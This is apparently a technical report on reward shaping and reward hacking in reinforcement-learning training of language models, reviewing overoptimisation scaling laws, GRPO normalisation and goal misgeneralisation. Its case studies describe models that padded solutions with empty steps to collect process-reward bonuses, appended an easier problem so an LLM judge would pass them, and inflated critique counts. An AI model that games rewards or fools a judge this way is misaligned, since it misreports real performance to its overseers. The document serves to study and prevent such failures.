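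The short answer earns 0.1 more reward than the full attempt on hopeless questions, while the full attempt earns 0.9 more on solvable ones. Division turns both margins into the same advantage, so training pushes the model towards short answers because there are more hopeless questions. If the model started with an even mix of short answers and full attempts, its success rate falls from 20% to zero and its average reward from 0.25 to 0.1. The limit of β on lost success doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the policy with the highest reward and training is moving away from that policy. A model that could recognise hopeless questions would do much better, since it could give short answers to those alone.

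### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that computes the advantage as the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The tidy wrong answer in the first group now has an advantage of 0.075, while a lone correct answer would have 0.75, which matches the one-to-ten ratio set by β = 0.1. In the example with short answers, the solvable questions would count nine times as much as the hopeless ones, and the model would learn to make full attempts.

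This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When every answer in a group fails, only the bonus still distinguishes them. Adam, an optimiser that many projects use, also scales its steps to the recent size of the updates, so if nearly every group fails, tiny advantages can still change the model substantially.

When the reward measures only success, dividing by the group's standard deviation matters little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test with a one-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for a standard run, a difference no larger than the spread between runs. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) helps explain why. In groups of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation ranges only from 0.33 to 0.5 whenever a group contains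 both right and wrong answers, so the division changes the groups' relative weights by a factor of at most 1.51.

Fractional rewards are different because dividing by each group's standard deviation can amplify small ones. That paper trained models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of people who had named the item. If 40 people had responded, an item with one vote could get the same advantage as an item with 40 votes in another group. One run drifted far from its starting model after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled its output length, so they treat the amplification as a worst case. In tests on that second model, dividing by the standard deviation even helped.

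Division can also change where training with a bonus settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated this effect for a bonus that rewards varied answers. Division shifted the final mix of answers by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results from trained nine-billion-parameter models were within 0.01 of the prediction.

As a third option, *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising success and the bonus separately and then adding them, because standardising their sum discards information. If a group has only two answers and one is neither correct nor tidy, for instance, the other gets the same advantage whether it is correct and tidy or merely tidy. The designer has to multiply the bonus by its weight β after standardising it, because a β applied earlier cancels in every group, including those with correct answers.

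### A bonus that cancels

A bonus that is equal for every answer in a group raises the logged reward but causes no proxy optimisation, because subtracting the group's average reward removes the bonus from the update. The proof in *Goldilocks RL* implies this result. For example, adding 0.1 to each of the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 leaves the correct answer's advantage at 1.73. The bonus also cancels when the advantage isn't divided by the group's standard deviation. It can vary from question to question, as long as all answers to the same question receive the same amount.

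A nearly constant bonus can still affect training. If 99% of answers are tidy, the format reward looks flat in the logs, but about 8% of groups of eight still contain an untidy answer. When all eight answers are wrong and only one is untidy, the untidy answer gets an advantage of −2.65, regardless of β.

### Measuring the rise and fall

These calculations show what can happen, but not how the true objective behaves over a whole training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then supplies the reward. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and checking it against people throughout training would be expensive.

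Gao and his colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and validated smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

They measured how far a model had moved with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the optimised model's answers with those of the starting model. If d is its square root, the gold score followed one of two formulas:

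best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(u − v·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(u − v·log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The numbers u and v depend on the proxy and the method. (The paper calls them α and β, but this report uses β for the weight of a bonus.) The gold score starts at 0, u sets its initial gain, and v sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain.

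In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at distance d = u/(2v) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy score kept rising throughout. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

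Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, so it keeps favouring length after extra length stops helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline by themselves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, then under standard assumptions, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would improve the gold score by less than expected, but wouldn't lower it. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline.

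Many projects subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that starting point. It only made the model stop moving away sooner, much as ending the run early would have. This result may depend on the training settings used.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with openly available models and mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. A large KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2, prevented the decline but significantly reduced performance. When they used five proxies and made the reward low if the proxies disagreed or if any one of them gave a low score, a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent the decline, without notably reducing performance.

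### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the designer allows. In a simplified mathematical model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

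√min(log M, K)

While K is smaller than log M, the designer can gain by optimising further. Beyond that point the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, so 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the divergence, and √log M rises by about 40%.

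The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. The exact form of the dependence is less certain because, for the smallest proxy, the researchers could not distinguish √log M from log M, although they clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M.

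Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one, and they leave human preferences for future work. Their result changes the advice on how far to optimise a proxy, but nobody has yet shown that the same rule predicts the peak in a reinforcement learning run, which is a larger gap in the evidence for somebody training a policy.

### Which rewards are safe to pursue?

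Earlier in 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when it is impossible to raise a proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but safe, because a higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

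The robot has only eight possible policies because it either cleans each room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can also choose at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Even a tiny β can therefore make a reward hackable, because an agent can change its mix of behaviours slightly and lose so little success that the bonus outweighs the loss.

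Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies when its boundary terms cancel properly. A bonus that preserves only the best policy can rank two weaker policies in the wrong order, so success may fall as training moves toward the best policy.

The theorem covers only whether hacking is possible. According to the paper that presents it, a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive to usefully define a good proxy. For a bonus, the practical question is how likely training is to find a harmful change.

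In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agent's neural network and, in some tasks, the length of training or the precision of the agent's actions. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt.

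In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the slip road, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway keep their speed but left the waiting passengers stuck. Because the change was sudden, extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it. Longer training had a similar effect in the Atari game, where the true reward at first improved along with the flawed one and then declined.

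A correlation check at the start would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the flawed and true rewards over 30 episodes, early in training and again when the flawed reward peaked. The correlation weakened with training but usually stayed positive, even where the true reward had fallen. It was negative only in the setting with the stopped cars.

The two sets of experiments gave different results for larger policies. Gao and colleagues found that a model with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was no wider. They compared only those two sizes, while Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

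### From learned rewards to a reliable success check

When the whole reward comes from a learned model, the true score can fall a long way while the reward rises, because no part of the reward measures the true goal directly. Including a reliable success check helps limit the fall. By the same arithmetic that gives the limit of β, if the average reward ends no lower than it began, success on the training tasks can have fallen by at most β times the rise in the average bonus. A collapse on those tasks therefore requires a large β, a bonus that accumulates over many steps, or an algorithm that can lower the average reward, as GRPO with division can.

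There is no comparable limit on how much success a stall can forgo. A model could stay at a success rate of 8% while learning to earn the full bonus, even if a run without the bonus would have reached 60%. Its average reward would rise throughout, so the inequality would still hold.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards. Four measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight, and training on only one of these four lowered the true reward. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured in too few places, and training on four of them lowered the true reward. A bonus added to a reliable check is more like a wrong weight than a wrong measure, which suggests a lower risk, but nine cases are too few to establish a rate.

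A bonus can help early and hurt later, so a good result at step 100 doesn't guarantee one at step 1,000. This general pattern transfers better than the fitted formulas, whose constants describe particular reward models and whose curves come from setups with no success check to limit the decline. The results on learned rewards apply most directly when the bonus comes from a learned model, such as a process reward model. The policy can then find steps that score well but aren't sound, and the success check detects these only when they change the final answer.

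## What happened when language models were paid for reasoning steps or tool use?

A language model that earns a bonus for each sound step of reasoning can raise its reward by solving more problems or by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, measured which of these happens by training the same model repeatedly under different rewards. (Jiaxuan Gao, the first author, is not the Gao who ran the gold-model experiments.)

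They started from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses a second network to estimate future reward. The model received the basic reward when its final answer matched an answer key. They tested on the MATH test set, a collection of competition problems, after making sure none of its questions appeared in training.

They then added a bonus from either a process reward model, which scored each step from 0 to 1, or an outcome reward model, which estimated whether a complete solution was correct. In the table, greedy accuracy is the language model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely next piece of text, and sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it picks each piece at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

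| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success + process scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success + standardised process scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success + standardised process scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Success + process scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
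| Success + process scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success + process scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Adding the outcome score changed almost nothing. The researchers suggest that an estimate of correctness adds little when training already uses the true answers.

Adding the raw process scores cut the model's greedy accuracy to less than half its starting value after one epoch, or pass through the training questions. Standardising the scores, as GRPO does with rewards, only delayed the damage. After two epochs that run was within a point of the success-only run, so a test then would have shown little wrong. By the fifth epoch it had lost more than 17 points.

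### Why empty steps paid more than right answers

Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step's score a weight of 1. Six extra steps that score 0.9 each add 5.4 to the reward, so a wrong solution with six more such steps than a right one gets the higher reward. In the notation R = c + βb, β is 0.2 per step, so the limit on how much success can be lost reaches 100 percentage points after five steps.

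During training, the model's solutions became longer and the number of steps rose sharply. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, began with steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". These contained no mathematics, but the process reward model scored the first five steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps contained a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution received a total reward of 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

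The low scores near the end didn't stop the model from padding because they were still above zero. At 0.12 per step, 42 meaningless steps earn slightly more than a correct answer. Training also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, but it didn't prevent the padding.

The process reward model's training labels help explain why it gave empty steps high scores. The researchers had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times, and they labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step such as "Understand pattern" contributes nothing, but it leaves the problem as solvable as it was before, so it would usually count as correct.

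Other process reward models learn from labels that record whether each step is correct in itself. These labels wouldn't obviously solve the problem, since an empty step contains no error. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, discusses both kinds of label.

A process reward model with this weakness can still be useful outside training. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among several finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they may suffer severe reward hacking. Training on the scores makes solutions padded with a hundred empty steps common. A model that hasn't been trained on the scores rarely produces such a solution, so a reward model used only to choose among its solutions seldom has to judge one.

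### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes that stop the bonus from growing with the number of steps. Write p(k) for the process score of step k, and r(k) for the bonus that the step earns. The first change, Clip, chooses a threshold η and sets

r(k) = min(p(k) − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a step that scores 0.97 receives a bonus of 0 and one that scores 0.12 receives −0.78. No step can receive a positive bonus, so padding never raises the reward, though padding with steps above the threshold doesn't lower it either. This may favour short solutions, because each additional step risks another deduction.

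The second change, Delta, pays the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. For a solution with K steps,

r(k) = p(k) − p(k+1) for every step before the second-to-last

r(K−1) = p(K−1)

r(K) = 0

The last step earns no bonus because the success reward already covers the final answer. Suppose a five-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7 for its first four steps. Its total bonus is

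(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.95) + (0.95 − 0.7) + 0.7 + 0 = 0.9

The later scores cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. Only the first step's score is left, so adding steps doesn't change the total bonus. That bonus can't exceed 1, while a correct answer earns 5.

Delta still gives the model feedback on later steps because training credits each step with the total reward from that step onwards. In the example, the bonuses from the third step on add up to 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.95, which is the third step's own score. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score, plus the reward for the final answer.

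Delta alone leaves a small incentive to keep writing. A model gets no bonus for its last step, but if it writes one more plausible step before concluding, it gets credit for that step's score. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive because a clipped score is never positive. That may be one reason the combination had the highest greedy accuracy, though it was less than a point ahead of Delta alone.

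### How much did the repaired bonus help?

Combining Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but improved little on rewarding success alone. Gao and colleagues tested the combination on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with the success reward alone, it raised greedy accuracy on the MATH test set by 0.22 to 0.86 percentage points for five models and lowered it by 0.42 points for the sixth.

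Sampled accuracy gives somewhat stronger evidence, because it rose for all six models, by 0.41 to 1.84 points. The share of questions a model solved at least once in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point in every case, so the bonus seems to have made the models more consistent on questions they could already solve. Each figure describes a single trained model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but it is clearly much smaller than the harm the raw scores caused.

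The researchers also examined two common remedies for padding, without full training runs. They padded a correct solution and recalculated its reward. With a length penalty, a solution padded with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step could still get a higher reward than the original. Dividing the process scores by the number of steps did better on those two tests, but the padded version still got the higher reward when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

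### Rewarding the share of correct steps

Paying for the share of correct steps, instead of their number, looks like an easy way to stop padding. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried this on a maths model with seven billion parameters, which they trained with GRPO. A second language model acted as judge. It ruled on each step and then on the solution as a whole, and the reward was

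R = 0.6 × (verdict on the solution) + 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct)

The model received no reward if its answer broke certain format rules. The reward included a bonus, but the bonus was added to a judge's verdict rather than to a comparison with an answer key.

Solutions still grew longer. The model's solution to one problem had 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, by which point the model had split simple additions into several calculations. Training reward rose steadily, but this reward design had the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

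Splitting steps raises the reward by increasing the share of steps judged correct. If the judge rejects two of 19 steps, that share is 89.5%. If the model splits its easy steps until there are 39, and the judge still rejects two, it rises to 94.9%. This adds only about 0.02 to the reward, but when all 16 solutions in a group receive the same overall verdict, GRPO scales such small differences up to full-sized advantages.

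Another design produced the opposite behaviour. It gave each correct step 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps, and this part made up 20% of the training signal. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. A solution with only correct steps earns a total of 1 whatever its length, so the raw reward doesn't explain this. The algorithm, however, first subtracts the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.05, a correct one-step solution is left with 0.95, while a correct ten-step solution is left with 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. (Dividing by the standard deviation affects both equally.)

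The most accurate design used the judge's verdicts on individual steps to choose which parts of a solution to train on, without adding anything to the reward for those steps. It reinforced only the accepted steps in successful solutions and discouraged only the rejected steps in failed ones. The model averaged 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% when training used only the overall verdict. Solutions still kept getting longer when the researchers left out a penalty on the number of steps, because the judge found few of the errors in long solutions.

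### When a judge replaces the success check

The most severe failure in *ScalePRM* occurred without a bonus, when Rahman and colleagues used the judge's overall verdict as the whole reward and at first set no format rules. The model learned to attempt the problem and then append a different problem that it could solve. The judge evaluated the appended problem and passed the response. Training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

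The bonus term of the gap was zero, and check error accounted for almost all of the difference. Reducing β can't help with such a failure because there is no bonus to reduce. In the experiment by Gao's team, by contrast, the success check was accurate, but the bonus from raw process scores outweighed it.

Rahman and colleagues fixed the problem of appended solutions with three format rules. A response had to contain exactly one marked answer and one boxed expression, with no text after the answer, and any violation reduced the reward to zero. With these rules in place, the model trained on the judge's verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for the model trained on the answer key and 34.5% for the starting model. When the researchers averaged over 16 attempts at each question, the two trained models scored 45.2% and 41.4%, about the same gap.

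Surprisingly, a judge without the answers trained a better model than a reward based on the answer key did. One possible reason is that the judge rejects some solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The comparison also favours the judge in that only its reward included the format rules, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judging the reasoning and how much from enforcing the format.

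Rahman and colleagues tried a third substitute for the success check, treating the most common answer among the model's 16 solutions as correct. The results initially kept pace with the answer-key run but collapsed after 150 training steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Paying for critiques

Guessing rarely produces the right answer in mathematics, but in other tasks a correct outcome is much weaker evidence of good reasoning, which makes a process bonus more attractive. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses to a request, write critiques of them and choose the better one. (This is a different team from the one that ran the key-and-door experiments.) A model that guesses will choose correctly about half the time. They found that even leading models wrote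 flawed critiques for 20% to 30% of their correct choices.

They therefore added a bonus for critiques that matched those written by people. Their first version measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model responded by producing far too many critiques. Training reward went up, but performance on the benchmarks got worse. (They give no figures for this run.)

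Recall never falls when a model adds another point, so a model can raise it by listing every conceivable fault. The team switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one. Suppose the human critic made three points. A model that makes four points, two of which match, has a recall of 67%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 57%. If it makes 20 points and covers all three, its recall rises to 100%, but its precision drops to 15% and its F1 to 26%.

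A check on existing critiques wouldn't have revealed the difference. Before training, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand to see how well each measure identified the good ones. Recall and F1 were both 86% accurate with the scoring model and settings they eventually used. With a more expensive scoring model, recall reached 94%, the best result in the comparison. The critiques came from models that had not yet been trained on either measure, so they contained little of the excess that training on recall would later encourage.

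With F1, the bonus improved choices on held-out comparisons. The model earned 1 for the correct choice, plus the bonus if the choice was correct and its critique resembled the human one closely enough. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, chose better with this reward than with a reward for the choice alone, from about step 70 until training ended at step 150.

The researchers also extended the bonus to training data without human critiques, using another model to predict what the reward would have been. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 55.5% for the smaller model, compared with 53.5% when the reward on that data was only for correct choices. For the larger model, the figures were 63.6% and 61.7%.

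Longer training exposed a weakness in F1 as well. The models began to repeat the same critique, and their responses became extremely long. The process reward rose while the reward for correct choices fell. Precision had discouraged irrelevant points, but the scoring model had evidently been rewarding duplicates of relevant ones. The team then instructed it to check for repeated arguments before measuring similarity.

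### A search agent with five reward terms

Tool use offers more ways to earn a bonus, because a designer can reward how the agent searches as well as what it answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a question-answering agent built on a model with four billion parameters. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

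- a positive term for the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, measured by F1
- a positive term for grounding, based on whether the words of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for searches that resembled earlier ones
- a penalty for badly formed tool calls

The agent could get the grounding bonus and avoid all the penalties whether its answer was right or wrong. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while held-out exact match (the share of new questions where the agent's answer was identical to the reference) fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%.

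At step 1,000, about 88% of answers were grounded, and the agent made roughly one search per question. An agent could easily satisfy the four extra terms this way, by searching once, copying something from the result and stopping. It would then fail on the questions in several test sets that require one fact to find another. But Verma describes an agent that learned to search a lot, which doesn't fit the accompanying table's figure of about one search per question.

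The account is also inconsistent about step 1,302. In the narrative, reward was still rising at that point as accuracy fell, but the table lists a collapse, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse returned at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit wasn't the cause. The comparison between steps 500 and 1,000 is more reliable evidence of a gap because the narrative and the table agree on it.

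Even that comparison comes from one practitioner's project, and the table doesn't give the number of test questions. Some of the project's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, and Verma later found that scores from those small tests could be off by several points. So the 6.9-point drop is suggestive, but its size is uncertain.

A run without the extra terms would show how much of the drop they caused. Verma trained an agent on answer overlap alone, but it began making too many tool calls and collapsed, and he stopped the run around step 600. The agent with all five terms trained for longer. Verma's explanation is that different terms stop providing a useful signal at different times. For example, answers with the same overlap can still differ in grounding or cost.

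The extra terms may therefore have kept training going past the point where answer overlap alone failed, but they may also have let the agent get more reward for worse answers. Verma's next version kept the terms but scaled them by how correct the answer was.

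## Why can a bonus help on the training tasks and fail on new ones?

Suppose an agent is trained to escape mazes within 20 steps. It could learn to look for the door, which takes 12 steps and works in 95% of both training and new mazes. Or it could memorise where the door is in each training maze, which takes 6 steps and works in 95% of training mazes but only 20% of new ones.

If the reward measures success alone, the two policies tie at 0.95. Suppose each escape also earns a speed bonus equal to 0.1 times the share of steps left unused. Looking for the door then earns 0.95 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.988, while relying on memory earns 0.95 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 1.017. The memory policy now has the higher reward, although its training success is the same and its success on new mazes is 75 points lower.

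The limit of β on lost success can't prevent this, because it applies only to the training tasks. Giving the bonus only for escapes doesn't prevent it either. A bonus for looking around would instead favour the policy that works everywhere.

The two policies differ because of distribution shift, a difference between the tasks or conditions of training and those of testing.

### Memorised tasks and shortcuts

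An agent that has memorised its training tasks knows details that no other task shares. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a probable case of this. A model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks programs against specifications, and the verifier's results determined its reward. Late in training, the reward on the training problems kept improving, but the reward on held-out problems no longer followed. Both were measured with the same reward, so the gap can't come from a bonus added to only one of them. The paper interprets the gap as overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to peculiarities of the training problems.

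A shortcut is a general rule that happens to work on the training tasks. It can be harder to detect than memorisation, because it also works on new tasks from the same source. If every maze generator in a project puts the door in the north wall, an agent that always heads north will also pass a test on new mazes from those generators.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

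The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin. It had learned to move right, which had earned the full reward in every training level. (It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence.)

This experiment had no bonus, and the reward was correct. The agent failed because it had never seen a coin anywhere else during training. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the test.

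A second game is closer to the problem with bonuses. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because they appear more often than rewards. Milestones also occur more often than rewards, which is why designers attach bonuses to them. A bonus for each key would probably have strengthened the agent's pursuit of keys, but the bonus would have looked harmless on the training levels.

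### Lost competence and the wrong goal

The CoinRun agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, defines this as an agent acting as if it were maximising some other reward in both training and testing, when doing so maximises the intended reward only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test.

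An agent can also fail because it can no longer act competently. Langosco and colleagues illustrated the difference with two agents in a small grid world. One walked reliably to where the goal used to be. The other had memorised a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. The researchers calculated the probability that each path came from an agent pursuing some goal, which was over 99.9% for the first agent and about 7% for the second. They acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

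The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans ahead with a model of its environment. Improving that model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the agent's plans serve the wrong goal, it will pursue that goal more effectively.

Better success checks don't necessarily solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment fits more than one goal, the agent may learn the wrong one, even when every evaluation during training is correct. In CoinRun, the designer would have to change the levels, because checking more carefully whether the agent got the coin would add no information.

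### Changes in tools, time limits and sampling

An agent's success rate can also fall when the tasks stay the same but the conditions change. A language-model agent works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and shows it the results. In *Orchard* (2026), coding agents solved 53.5% to 57.9% of their test tasks with the harness used in training, but 19.0% to 28.0% with a different one.

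*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) examined such failures in agents that had learned from recorded examples, without reinforcement learning. When the researchers renamed the action "click" to "press" in a shopping task, an agent kept issuing "click", even though the environment listed the available actions. In another task, an agent kept using the old command despite repeated error messages. Untrained agents almost never made this mistake.

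Some training aids have benefits that last after they are removed. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gave a coding agent written advice and custom tools during training. The gains from the advice remained after the researchers removed it, but removing the tools and related automation lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage points.

A trained model's success can drop when it is moved to a better harness. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), success fell when the researchers switched a trained model to a new harness that made better results possible. After further training, the new harness produced the best agent. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) recommends training with several harnesses from the beginning, because an agent trained with only one may depend on it to signal when to reflect and when to stop.

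The time limit can affect which model scores higher. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* measures time in rounds, each made up of one call to the language model and the resulting commands. The project's final agent, trained with a 20-round limit, completed 78.3% of test runs within five rounds, while Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger commercial model, completed 66.7%. Within 20 rounds, the trained agent completed 93.3% and Claude 100%. Testing with only one of these limits would have been misleading about which model was more capable.

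Another common difference is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its next piece of text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while a model trained by reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that higher temperatures often improved models trained by reinforcement learning but harmed models trained with the paper's own method, which makes a model more confident in its existing answers.

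This complicates any comparison between models trained with and without a bonus. According to *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), GRPO mainly makes a model more consistent, much as lowering the temperature would. A bonus that makes answers more or less varied could therefore change a test score without changing which problems the model can solve. For instance, the Clip model from the experiments on reasoning steps had lower greedy accuracy than the success-only model but higher sampled accuracy. Researchers also used different temperatures, length limits and numbers of attempts to test published reasoning models, according to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

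### Rewarding rare answers

Training on maths questions tends to make a model's answers less varied. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that this happens even on questions the model hasn't solved, where more variety might help it find the solution. They therefore tested a novelty bonus of

b = min(1, 1/√N)

where N is the number of times the model has given that final answer to that question during training. An answer earns 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth time.

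They trained two models with GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a bonus weight of 0.1 and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with a weight of 0.2. They added the bonus after GRPO had standardised the success reward, so a small weight kept the bonus small. To discourage the model from inventing odd answers to get the bonus, they trained it only on the reasoning that led to an answer, not on the answer itself.

Each model trained on 7,500 questions from the MATH collection and 3,840 harder ones from the DAPO collection. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged the test results over four sets of competition problems.

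The bonus consistently improved the paper's two measures of "training performance": the number of training questions the model had solved at least once so far, and the number of different answers it had tried on the questions it hadn't solved. The first number can't fall, even if the model later forgets how to solve a question. Both measure how widely the model searched, not its reward or current accuracy, so the experiment doesn't directly compare training reward with held-out success.

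The bonus improved test results only in some settings. The table shows the share of test questions that each method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) answered correctly in a single attempt.

| Method | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 23.1% | 21.8% | 38.5% | 40.3% |
| Plain bonus | 23.6% | 21.4% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
| UCB-Mean | 23.9% | 22.3% | 38.7% | 40.7% |
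| UCB-Con | 24.2% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 41.9% |
| Batch | 24.1% | 22.9% | 39.0% | 41.3% |

At its best checkpoint, the plain bonus gained half a point in one setting and lost about half a point in the other three. At the end of training, it was ahead by 1.8 and 1.2 points for Llama and behind by 0.9 and 0.7 points for Qwen. The Llama runs without a bonus had declined from their peaks by then, so some of the lead came from the runs with the bonus declining less. Neither Llama gain exceeded the standard deviation across the three runs without a bonus.

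### Does revisiting wrong answers do harm?

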